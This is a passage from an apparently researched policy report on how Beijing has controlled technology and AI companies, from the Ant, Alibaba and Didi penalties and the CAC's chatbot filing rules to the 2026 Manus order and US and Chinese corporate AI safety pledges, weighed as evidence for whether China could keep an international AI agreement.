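Ant then spent more than two and a half years restructuring. In April 2021 it agreed to become a financial holding company, which would put the whole group under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from over half to about 6%. On 7 July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). They also made it close Xianghubao, a service through which members shared one another's medical costs (Xu, *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M*, 2023). Ant still had neither a listing nor a holding-company licence, according to Caixin's *Ant Group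 Hit With $984 Million Fine as Years-Long Overhaul Wraps Up* (2023).

Licensing is powerful because the regulator can delay its decision. Ant could not operate in its new form without a licence, so the central bank could keep pressure on the company by waiting, without a court order or even a formal refusal.

### Alibaba's fine

Regulators also acted against Ma's other company, Alibaba, at the same time. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law, raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020 and fined it 18.228 billion yuan on 10 April 2021, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The offence was forcing merchants to "choose one from two", which barred shops on Alibaba from also selling on rival sites.

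The Anti-Monopoly Law allows fines of up to 10% of a year's sales, and Oxford Law Blogs (2021) suggests that SAMR chose this law because no other allowed so large a penalty. SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 sales in China of 455.712 billion yuan. The case took three and a half months. Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, which translates the decision, notes that Alibaba waived its right to a hearing.

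SAMR also sent Alibaba 16 points of "administrative guidance" on topics including search rankings, staff training, fees and openness to rival payment systems. It told the company to report on its compliance every year for three years. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* observes that much of this was unrelated to the offence SAMR had investigated. An American agency would normally have to negotiate a settlement or win in court to get such broad commitments.

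It isn't clear how much the penalty hurt Alibaba. Its executives said neither the fine nor the end of exclusive dealing would materially affect the business.

### Didi's year on the New York exchange

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, announced a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from signing up new customers. Two days later the CAC ordered app stores to remove the main Didi app, and soon afterwards 25 other Didi apps. The order cut off the company's growth, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

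Officials had reportedly warned Didi to delay the listing (Webster 2022), but the CAC had no clear power to forbid it. The review rules then in force mainly covered purchases by operators of critical infrastructure and did not apply to foreign listings. The CAC rewrote the rules afterwards, and since February 2022 a platform that holds data on more than a million users has had to pass a review before listing abroad.

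Didi left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022. On 21 July the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The CAC listed 16 violations involving 64.7 billion pieces of personal information, including 107 million records of passengers' faces and 12 million screenshots from their phones. It kept its national security findings secret. Didi's apps returned to app stores in January 2023.

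Didi's fine was over 4% of its annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). That law took effect in November 2021, four months after the review began. The CAC justified applying it by saying that Didi had kept breaking it. A company in a market democracy might have challenged that reasoning in court.

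| | Alibaba | Didi | Ant Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of fine | 10 April 2021 | 21 July 2022 | 7 July 2023 |
| Agency | SAMR | CAC | Central bank with the banking and securities regulators |
| Main legal basis | Anti-Monopoly Law | Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | Laws on corporate governance and consumer protection, among others |
| Fine (billion yuan) | 18.228 | 8.026 | 7.123 |
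| Other demands | End exclusive dealing; report yearly for three years | Fines on two executives | Close Xianghubao; compensate its users |

The CAC also accused Didi of refusing explicit instructions and of "feigning compliance". If that is true, one of China's best-known companies ignored its regulators for some time and presumably expected to go unpunished. This is hard to reconcile with American accounts of Chinese firms as arms of the state.

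### Inside the company: golden shares, party committees and founders

Since about 2020 Beijing has also used golden shares, which are less disruptive than fines and app removals. A state fund buys about 1% of a company, usually of the subsidiary that holds its Chinese licences, and gets a board seat or a veto that such a small shareholder would not normally have. In April 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese company and one of its three board seats. A fund connected to the CAC bought a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023.

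These stakes probably matter most for what platforms show their users. ByteDance has described its own as common for Chinese news and information platforms and irrelevant to its business abroad. The companies do not publish how the state's directors vote, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a director actively censors content or never objects to anything. A board seat should at least let officials learn of plans before they become public, which could have helped the CAC with Didi. Officials would learn less about a training run that managers never brought to the board.

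Party committees are much older and more widespread. The Communist Party's constitution requires a branch wherever three or more members work, and China's company law requires firms to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private firms, it has usually had less formal power and often handles recruitment, study sessions and staff welfare.

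In 2015 the Party told state-owned companies to write its role into their charters. The legal scholars Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt found that a small minority of listed private companies did the same voluntarily, and that politically connected firms were more likely to do so. This suggests that private firms add the Party to their charters partly to advertise their loyalty, but it does not establish that they then run their businesses differently.

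Alibaba's history gives little reason to rely on such committees. It had a party committee for more than a decade before the raid, and Ma is a Party member. Alibaba still engaged in the exclusive dealing that SAMR later punished, and Ma still gave his speech in October 2020. The committee may have had no reason to intervene, since the leadership had not yet objected to anything Alibaba was doing.

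Pressure on founders changed behaviour more visibly. Ma was rarely seen in public for months after the cancelled listing. Several other founders gave up their posts in 2021, and large companies pledged billions to Xi Jinping's campaign for "common prosperity". No published order required any of this. Such pressure could help Beijing carry out an AI agreement, because a handful of founders and chief executives could stop most frontier development in China quite quickly. But a foreign government could not read its terms, which is also a drawback of Washington's informal pressure on developers.

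### What an AI service must pass

The CAC runs China's standing system of control over AI products. Its legal basis is a set of rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot.

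Lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024 told Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, that it was stricter than the registration rule the text resembles. After a fairly easy algorithm registration, a company with a public product goes through a second filing. It submits its own test results, a list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data, and opens accounts so provincial officials can test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again.

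Scholars disagree on whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, reported that many firms only had to register. Matt Sheehan, another specialist on Chinese AI policy, thought officials were withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them, which would make it a licence in practice. The interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots at that time. One lawyer said a company could not really fail but could be stuck repeating the process for a long time.

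The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models by August 2024. By the end of 2025 the total was 748, plus 435 applications that run on models already filed, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 services and 955 applications by 31 October 2026, including 133 services and 224 applications accepted in September and October.

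The CAC was already struggling with the volume of filings in 2024, so examiners probably spend less time on each model now. The average filing in Beijing takes two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what companies should test. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of them. Eight of the risks concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial offences, seven other people's rights, and two the accuracy and usefulness of answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None specifically covers a model helping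 someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or escaping its developer's control.

A model could therefore pass and still be dangerous in the ways an international agreement would most likely address. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no Chinese body has both expertise in frontier risks and the authority to act on them. The CAC has the authority, but its expertise is in information control.

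The filing system also starts late, because Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a model far above any agreed limit and use it internally without filing anything. Still, the CAC gets compulsory access before a public launch, while CAISI gets access only if American developers agree. Beijing could add tests for weapons or cyberattacks without building a new system.

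Small products are harder to catch, as China's environment ministry found with small foam factories. In July 2026 the CAC said the first phase of a campaign had dealt with over 14,000 offending AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the number of services and applications on the CAC's lists in October. The campaign may have counted very minor tools, but many of the products had evidently reached the public before the regulator caught them.

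### A trillion dollars and few benefits

The three fines total 33.4 billion yuan, or about $5 billion. The crackdown as a whole cost Chinese technology firms about 200 times as much, more than $1 trillion in market value according to Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*. Some of that loss surely had other causes, such as pandemic lockdowns, rising interest rates and American threats to expel Chinese companies from US exchanges. But investors also had to consider which company would be next, and they could learn little about that from the fines.

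Zhang sees few if any benefits from the campaign. She argues that it brought in no new competitors, strengthened the dominance of the existing giants and badly damaged investors' confidence. But in *High Wire*, her book on the crackdown, Zhang (2024) finds one effect that the leadership might count as a success, which is that investors moved away from consumer internet businesses and towards the "hard" technologies that China needs to overtake the United States.

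Beijing's readiness to hurt Ant and Didi is weaker evidence about what it would do to DeepSeek or Alibaba's AI division, because AI is one of the technologies Beijing wants. In 2020 the leadership could believe that the country would manage well enough with fewer online loans.

### Laxity, crackdown, relief

Regulators tolerated these companies' conduct for years, then punished it within months. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, Didi's violations began in June 2015, six years before the agency's review. Alibaba's share of revenue from online retail platforms was 86% in 2015 and still 71% in 2019, and the State Administration for Market Regulation and its predecessors had let the company grow.

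Zhang explains this as a recurring cycle. In Zhang (2023), in *Agility Over Stability*, and later in *High Wire*, she traces the swings to the concentration of power at the top. While the leaders want growth, agencies leave successful firms alone. Once the leaders show displeasure, every agency has a reason to show zeal, and none wants to urge restraint. The companies comply readily, so nothing slows the campaign until the damage becomes obvious to the leaders, who then reverse course. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, she calls the system hierarchical, volatile and fragile.

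The record is consistent with rivalry between the agencies. SAMR, the CAC and the financial regulators each pursued a company under their own laws, and the CAC gained a new power over foreign listings. A company that satisfied one agency could still face action from another.

Beijing eased its pressure on technology firms when the economy weakened. By July 2023 consumption was sluggish, youth unemployment was rising and Beijing needed private business again, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted. Regulators announced a move to "normalised supervision" when they fined Ant and Tenpay, the payments arm of the internet group Tencent, according to Central Banking's *Chinese regulators impose fines on Ant Group and Tenpay*. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*, also interpreted the penalty as the end of the campaign.

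The campaign lasted 32 months, from the summons of Ma to the fine on Ant. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose might have to last for decades. If Zhang is right, enforcement would loosen and tighten several times over that period. Chinese developers would probably comply closely at first, while the leadership was watching them. Violations would become more likely some years later, when growth was slow, officials had other priorities and nobody had been punished for a while.

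Economic pressure would make this worse. Beijing relented over payment apps and ride-hailing when the economy suffered, and a halt to frontier AI would give companies and provinces a much stronger case for relief. Zhang also says, in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, that regulators have been rather lax with AI to give Chinese firms an advantage over American and European ones, so an agreement would first have to reverse that policy.

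The cycle might not repeat so neatly under a treaty. Because the crackdown was a domestic policy, no foreign government had a right to complain when Beijing eased it. A treaty partner would have that right, and could tell China's leaders the bad news that their subordinates keep from them. Foreign complaints played a similar role with CFC-11 emissions, but only because scientists could measure the gas from outside China.

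Political censorship is the other exception, and a more important one. Beijing has policed what its citizens can read online for over two decades, through booms and slumps, without a long pause. It employs large numbers of censors, makes companies employ more, and accepts the cost to business. The leadership regards political speech as a threat to its survival, whereas it saw Ant's loans and Didi's data mostly as problems to control. A promise about AI would probably last in China if its leaders came to fear an uncontrolled model as much as they fear an uncontrolled newspaper. The 31 risks in their own safety standard suggest that they did not fear AI that much in 2025.

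## The Manus order, travel approvals and military-civil fusion: Beijing's hold on AI firms

Ant Group and Didi did most of their business in China, so they had little choice but to obey its regulators. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), had moved to Singapore before its founders sold it to the American company Meta. In 2026 Beijing made them undo the sale. It also tightened control over who may invest in Chinese AI developers and where their researchers may travel. These actions test Beijing's power over AI firms more directly than the earlier crackdown did.

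### A startup that left China

Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, started out in Wuhan. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, set up in 2022, built the early version of Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. A Singapore company with almost the same name followed in about 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and quickly attracted users. It runs on Western language models and has never trained its own, as Crellin (2026) notes in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

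That spring Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury reportedly looked into the deal. In the summer Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. The move made raising American money easier and might have helped the company get advanced Nvidia chips, according to Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*.

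Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 and said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership". The two companies never disclosed the price, which the press put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with Chinese law, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026).

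In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China. The Financial Times reported that the government had barred the two co-founders from leaving. Chambers points out that the Journal described guidance, not a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The difference between guidance and a ban probably meant little to the founders, but an informal instruction leaves no document for a lawyer to challenge.

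In a single sentence published on 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and told the parties to withdraw. It gave no reasons, and Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) added none. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), Beijing had never before used its foreign-investment security rules to undo a completed deal.

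### The claim over a Singapore company

An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so China's right to intervene was not obvious. The security rules, which UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* gives in English, cover investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China. Investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them control of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. If officials prohibit a completed deal, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation, and Chinese law allows no appeal.

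The phrase "within China" is hard to apply to Manus, which had left. Chambers thinks the NDRC relied on the word "project" to resolve this, treating the early research in Beijing, the staff's move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous undertaking that had begun in China. Xiao also still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. Chambers's reading is plausible, but the NDRC has not confirmed it or explained how strong a company's Chinese connections must be before the rules apply.

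Chinese officials had other laws to choose from. O'Melveny explains that controls on exports of technology and data could not have reversed a change of ownership, and that a competition case would have been slow and required published reasons. The security rules let the government act with the fewest requirements. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic offered Washington much the same advantage.

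The United States has made a similar claim. In August 2020 it ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, almost three years after ByteDance had bought Musical.ly, the app that business was built on. But TikTok, with about 170 million American users, had a much clearer connection to the country. Congress published its reasons for the 2024 law that forced a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. ByteDance cut its stake to below 20% in early 2026, nearly five and a half years after the first order. Manus was independent again about four months after Beijing's order, although it was a far smaller company, with 105 employees.

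### Buying Manus back

Meta said the purchase had fully complied with the law, but it did not contest the order (Stanciuc 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*). By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and some of the startup's backers had reportedly received their share of the price. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*).

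Some of the former investors bought Manus back for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) lists Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG among them. Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part. Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder, according to an unnamed person close to Manus.

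Manus also had to delete data that some users had created since the day of the sale, though those users could save a copy and restore it two days later, according to Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026). By 2 September the founders were running the company independently again (Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026)).

The order could not erase what Meta's engineers had learned in the meantime. It also did not bring Manus back to China, at least at first. Manus said in August that it would keep its data in the United States and Singapore, although in June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

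Beijing could enforce the order without a court in Singapore or California because the founders were reportedly in China and unable to leave, and Tencent depends on the government's goodwill for its main business. This probably mattered more than the legal argument. Beijing would have had much less power over a team that had stayed abroad and had no Chinese investors. Gordon expects that some Chinese founders will now set up overseas from the start, which would make them harder to bind to any promise Beijing makes about AI.

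### Money, passports and places of registration

Beijing's other measures in 2026 are harder to pin down, because it has published only some of them.

| Measure | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment regulations, in force from 1 July | Allow security reviews of investments abroad and restrict transfers of technology through staff | Official text |
| Clearance for US investment | Makes leading AI firms ask before accepting American money | Press reports |
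| Travel approval | Makes senior AI researchers hand in their passports and ask before going abroad | Press reports |

Bloomberg reported on 24 April, three days before the Manus order, that Beijing was considering a requirement that technology companies get approval before taking American investment, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the NDRC and other agencies had already told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. The government has apparently not published a rule, so it is unclear whether this was a firm order, a warning or a trial.

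The travel controls reportedly began at DeepSeek, after its R1 model attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. They have since spread to other private companies, reportedly including Alibaba. Employers collect the passports of top researchers on the grounds that their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. Companies sometimes present this as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance. Similar rules have long applied to Chinese officials and many employees of state bodies, but mostly not to private engineers. The Next Web doubts that the controls will be easy to enforce if they expand to several thousand people.

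Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* translates the main articles of the published regulations. Article 13 forbids investors to transfer banned technology by sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work there or organising training. Transfers of restricted technology need permission. Article 15 extends security review to the later sale of assets abroad, which would have given officials a more direct way to stop the Manus deal. An investor who makes a prohibited investment and refuses to undo it faces a fine of 5% to 10% of the amount invested. Fu Fangjian, a finance professor at Singapore Management University, thinks the Manus case partly prompted the new rules.

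The securities regulator is also pushing companies to list in Hong Kong directly rather than through offshore holding companies, according to the law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. Moonshot was among the startups considering moving their registration back to China. Other founders cancelled plans to move abroad or raise money in the United States and Europe, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. The one-sentence Manus order evidently led many other companies to change their plans.

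### Could the same powers impose safety limits?

These measures are good evidence that Beijing could halt AI development if it wanted to. It can overrule a company's owners, cut off a source of money and stop people who know how to train frontier models from leaving the country. Restricting travel would be particularly useful, because researchers could otherwise restart a banned project wherever they found a new employer. The US government has no comparable way to keep an American engineer from taking a job in Abu Dhabi, although export-control law limits what the engineer may share there.

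But all of the measures kept technology in China, and none was meant to slow its development. Chambers says the Manus order was partly meant to protect the domestic AI industry and warn other founders not to sell to American giants. Tencent replaced Benchmark when it left, so the company lost an American backer without obviously losing any money. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by The Next Web, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in mid-2023. Most of that narrowing came before the new controls, so they did not cause it, but Beijing was plainly tightening its hold on an industry it wanted to succeed.

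A sale, a foreign investment or a trip abroad also leaves a record with a registry, a bank or the border police, but a training run on chips that a company already owns does not. To police training runs, Beijing would need inspectors who understood what the chips were doing, and it does not yet have a body equipped for this. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, as the Asia Society notes, lists the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers. But as far as anyone outside China knows, officials have not yet stopped a Chinese company from training a model because of such dangers.

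The travel controls could even make a Chinese promise harder to verify. A researcher whose employer holds her passport could not easily use the asylum that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty offers whistleblowers. For that protection to work, Beijing would have to loosen its control over the people it relies on to carry out the agreement.

### Military-civil fusion

Some American officials think China's promises about private firms would mean little because those firms are so closely tied to the armed forces. They usually point to military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian firms, research and technology serve the armed forces, and vice versa.

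Chinese leaders since Mao have wanted civilian industry to help equip the military. The phrase "military-civil fusion" became common under Hu Jintao, and Xi Jinping made the policy a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the Party created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, headed by Xi. Officials have used the phrase much less in public since about 2020, after the US government began citing it as a reason for sanctions, but the policy has continued under vaguer names.

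The military-civil fusion commission coordinates policy between ministries, provinces and the military. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), under the Central Military Commission, buys the equipment. Since 2015 it has advertised some of its needs on a procurement website, where companies and universities can bid. They need a security clearance to work on secret projects and may need further licences to work on weapons. In 2018 the military also set up a small team in Shenzhen to find useful commercial technology quickly, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does in Silicon Valley. The PLA does not need to buy open-weight models, since it can download them like anyone else.

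The best public evidence on who supplies the PLA with AI comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with long military ties were the leading suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership, which CSET calls nontraditional vendors, and most of these were founded after 2010.

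That proportion counts companies, not money, so a startup that sold the PLA two small pieces of software weighs as much as a conglomerate with dozens of large contracts. It also leaves out the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract. The PLA does not publish its most secret contracts, which probably go disproportionately to the state groups, and a private company may have state investors that it does not report. The study shows that many private companies sell AI to the Chinese military, but not that they do most of the work. A company that supplies drone software or image analysis may also not be able to train a frontier model.

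Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai warned against overrating the policy in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that American officials often mistake an ambition for an accomplished fact. Beijing adopted the strategy largely because its defence sector was closed and inefficient, and because it envied the Pentagon's links with American companies. State-owned conglomerates had protected their market, and private firms faced many barriers to entry. On this view, it is wrong to assume that every Chinese company already works for the PLA.

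CSET's figures suggest that the barriers have since fallen for smaller suppliers. They do not really refute Kania and Laskai, because a military can have hundreds of new suppliers and still make poor use of what they sell. Fusion is probably now real in procurement, but outsiders seem to know little about how much it has improved Chinese weapons or whether the PLA can direct the research of a company like DeepSeek.

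### Moving the work to the military

If Beijing promised that no Chinese company would train a model above some limit, it could keep that promise while a military institute took over the companies' chips and researchers. An agreement can close this loophole by covering every entity, including the armed forces, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does in its ban on large training runs. Checking compliance is harder, because military sites are where governments are least willing to admit foreign inspectors.

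Because this would be cheating by the state itself, military-civil fusion casts more doubt on Beijing's intentions than on its ability to control private firms. Fusion may also be less useful for cheating than it sounds. If Kania and Laskai are right about the obstacles, the PLA would struggle to absorb a frontier laboratory and keep it productive. The transfer might also be visible, since hundreds of well-known researchers would have to stop publishing and releasing products. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb after noticing that their papers on fission had disappeared from the journals.

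Chinese officials could raise the same doubt about the United States. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Since April 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting, according to the Asia Society. An American president who wanted to continue banned work in secret would already have staff with security clearances, classified facilities and willing contractors. To Beijing, this arrangement must look much like military-civil fusion, and it arguably works better than the Chinese version.

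The main difference is that an American company can refuse publicly. Anthropic did, and although the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, the dispute made the military's demands public. A Chinese company that refused the PLA would be unlikely to disclose it. Beijing therefore has somewhat better warning of what Washington is doing than Washington has of what Beijing is doing, but only when a company objects. If the Pentagon found a willing developer, the work could stay as secret as it would in China.

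## Company safety pledges in the United States and China

AI companies have also made safety promises that no law required, first in the United States in 2023 and then in China in 2024. The promises overlap a good deal, so if the two governments cannot agree on a treaty, they might be tempted to rely on these promises instead.

### Three pledges

The Biden administration obtained the first pledge in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Eight more signed in September and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies agreed to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the trained parameters). They also agreed to reward outsiders who find security flaws, help people recognise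 AI-made sound and images, report what each model can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

The July version of the pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company that never caught up with GPT-4 would not have had to test any of its models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own current best. The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

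Britain and South Korea obtained the second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including one from China, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The signatories repeated nearly the whole White House list. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

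In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu and Ant Group, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found that some of the language was identical to that of the Seoul commitments, and took this as a sign that the Chinese drafters had worked from the Seoul text.

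| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | US government | British and South Korean governments | An alliance guided by China's industry ministry |
| Signatories | 16 | 16, later 20 | 17, later 22 |
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders, including for biological and cyber risks | Red-teaming for severe and new threats | Red-teaming before release, and tests of reliability in fields such as health care and finance |
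| When to stop | No promise | When the company cannot bring risks below its own threshold | No promise, though companies set their own "risk baselines" |
| Security | Guard unreleased weights | Guard unreleased weights | Guard data and infrastructure; take precautions with open-source releases |
| Informing governments | Share information on risks | Share details too sensitive to publish | No specific promise |
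| Informing the public | Report abilities, limits and safety tests | Publish a safety framework | Disclose safety measures, abilities, limits and risks |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None |

Only the Seoul signatories clearly promised restraint. A company could arguably keep every promise in the White House or Chinese pledges and still release a new model that it had found could help someone make a biological weapon. Singer suggests that the Chinese drafters left out such red lines because Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its crackdown on technology companies.

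### How private the Chinese pledge is

The Chinese pledge is less independent of the government than its own description as industry self-regulation suggests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted it. The same ministry guides the alliance that published it, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. Two of the first 17 signatories belong to the state-owned telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom.

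Governments were also behind the other two pledges, but they had little power over a company that ignored its promise. The US Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken public promise as deceiving customers, though the vague wording of the White House text would make that hard to prove. In China, the ministry sets industrial standards and its think tank tests AI models, so a company that openly ignored the pledge would risk more than its reputation.

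Singer notes that a pledge the alliance produced in 2019 and 2020 helped shape China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A foreign government can therefore treat the 2024 pledge as a hint of what Beijing might one day require, but can learn little from it about what DeepSeek or Alibaba would do if the government left them alone.

The conveners can also revise the text themselves. In July 2025 CAICT presented a new version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), on behalf of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international AI safety discussions. The new version added promises to cooperate with other countries and to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. It dropped a 2024 passage on assessing "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the closest the original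 came to addressing the danger of losing control of AI.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader objected in the comments that the new version was a plan for future work and that companies had not yet signed it. The reader is probably right, since CAICT's announcement names only research institutions as having launched the new version.

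### What sixteen companies could show

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check this from outside. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

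The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association of leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This matters for any agreement on restraint because no government can recall a stolen model. But a few of the 11 barely develop their own models, and Meta was publicly releasing the weights of its best models anyway.

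Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor access to their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made much the same point about treaties, arguing that compliance looks best where it is least burdensome.

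Companies scored highest on marking AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them had no models that generate sound or images and received the points automatically. The eight that had such models averaged 84%.

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that it broke the promise. Companies had agreed to publish what they did only under the commitment on public reporting, and a careful company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned a point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its services makes abuse harder to detect. Nobody can tell from the scores whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same without it.

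Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each promise about six months after making it. Eighteen of the Chinese signatories did something similar in July 2025, seven months after the first companies signed. According to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, they published accounts of 43 practices, covering areas such as safety teams, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. The companies wrote these accounts themselves, so the accounts are no better as evidence than the documents in the American study, but the White House had not asked its signatories to publish even self-written accounts.

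### Who has published a framework

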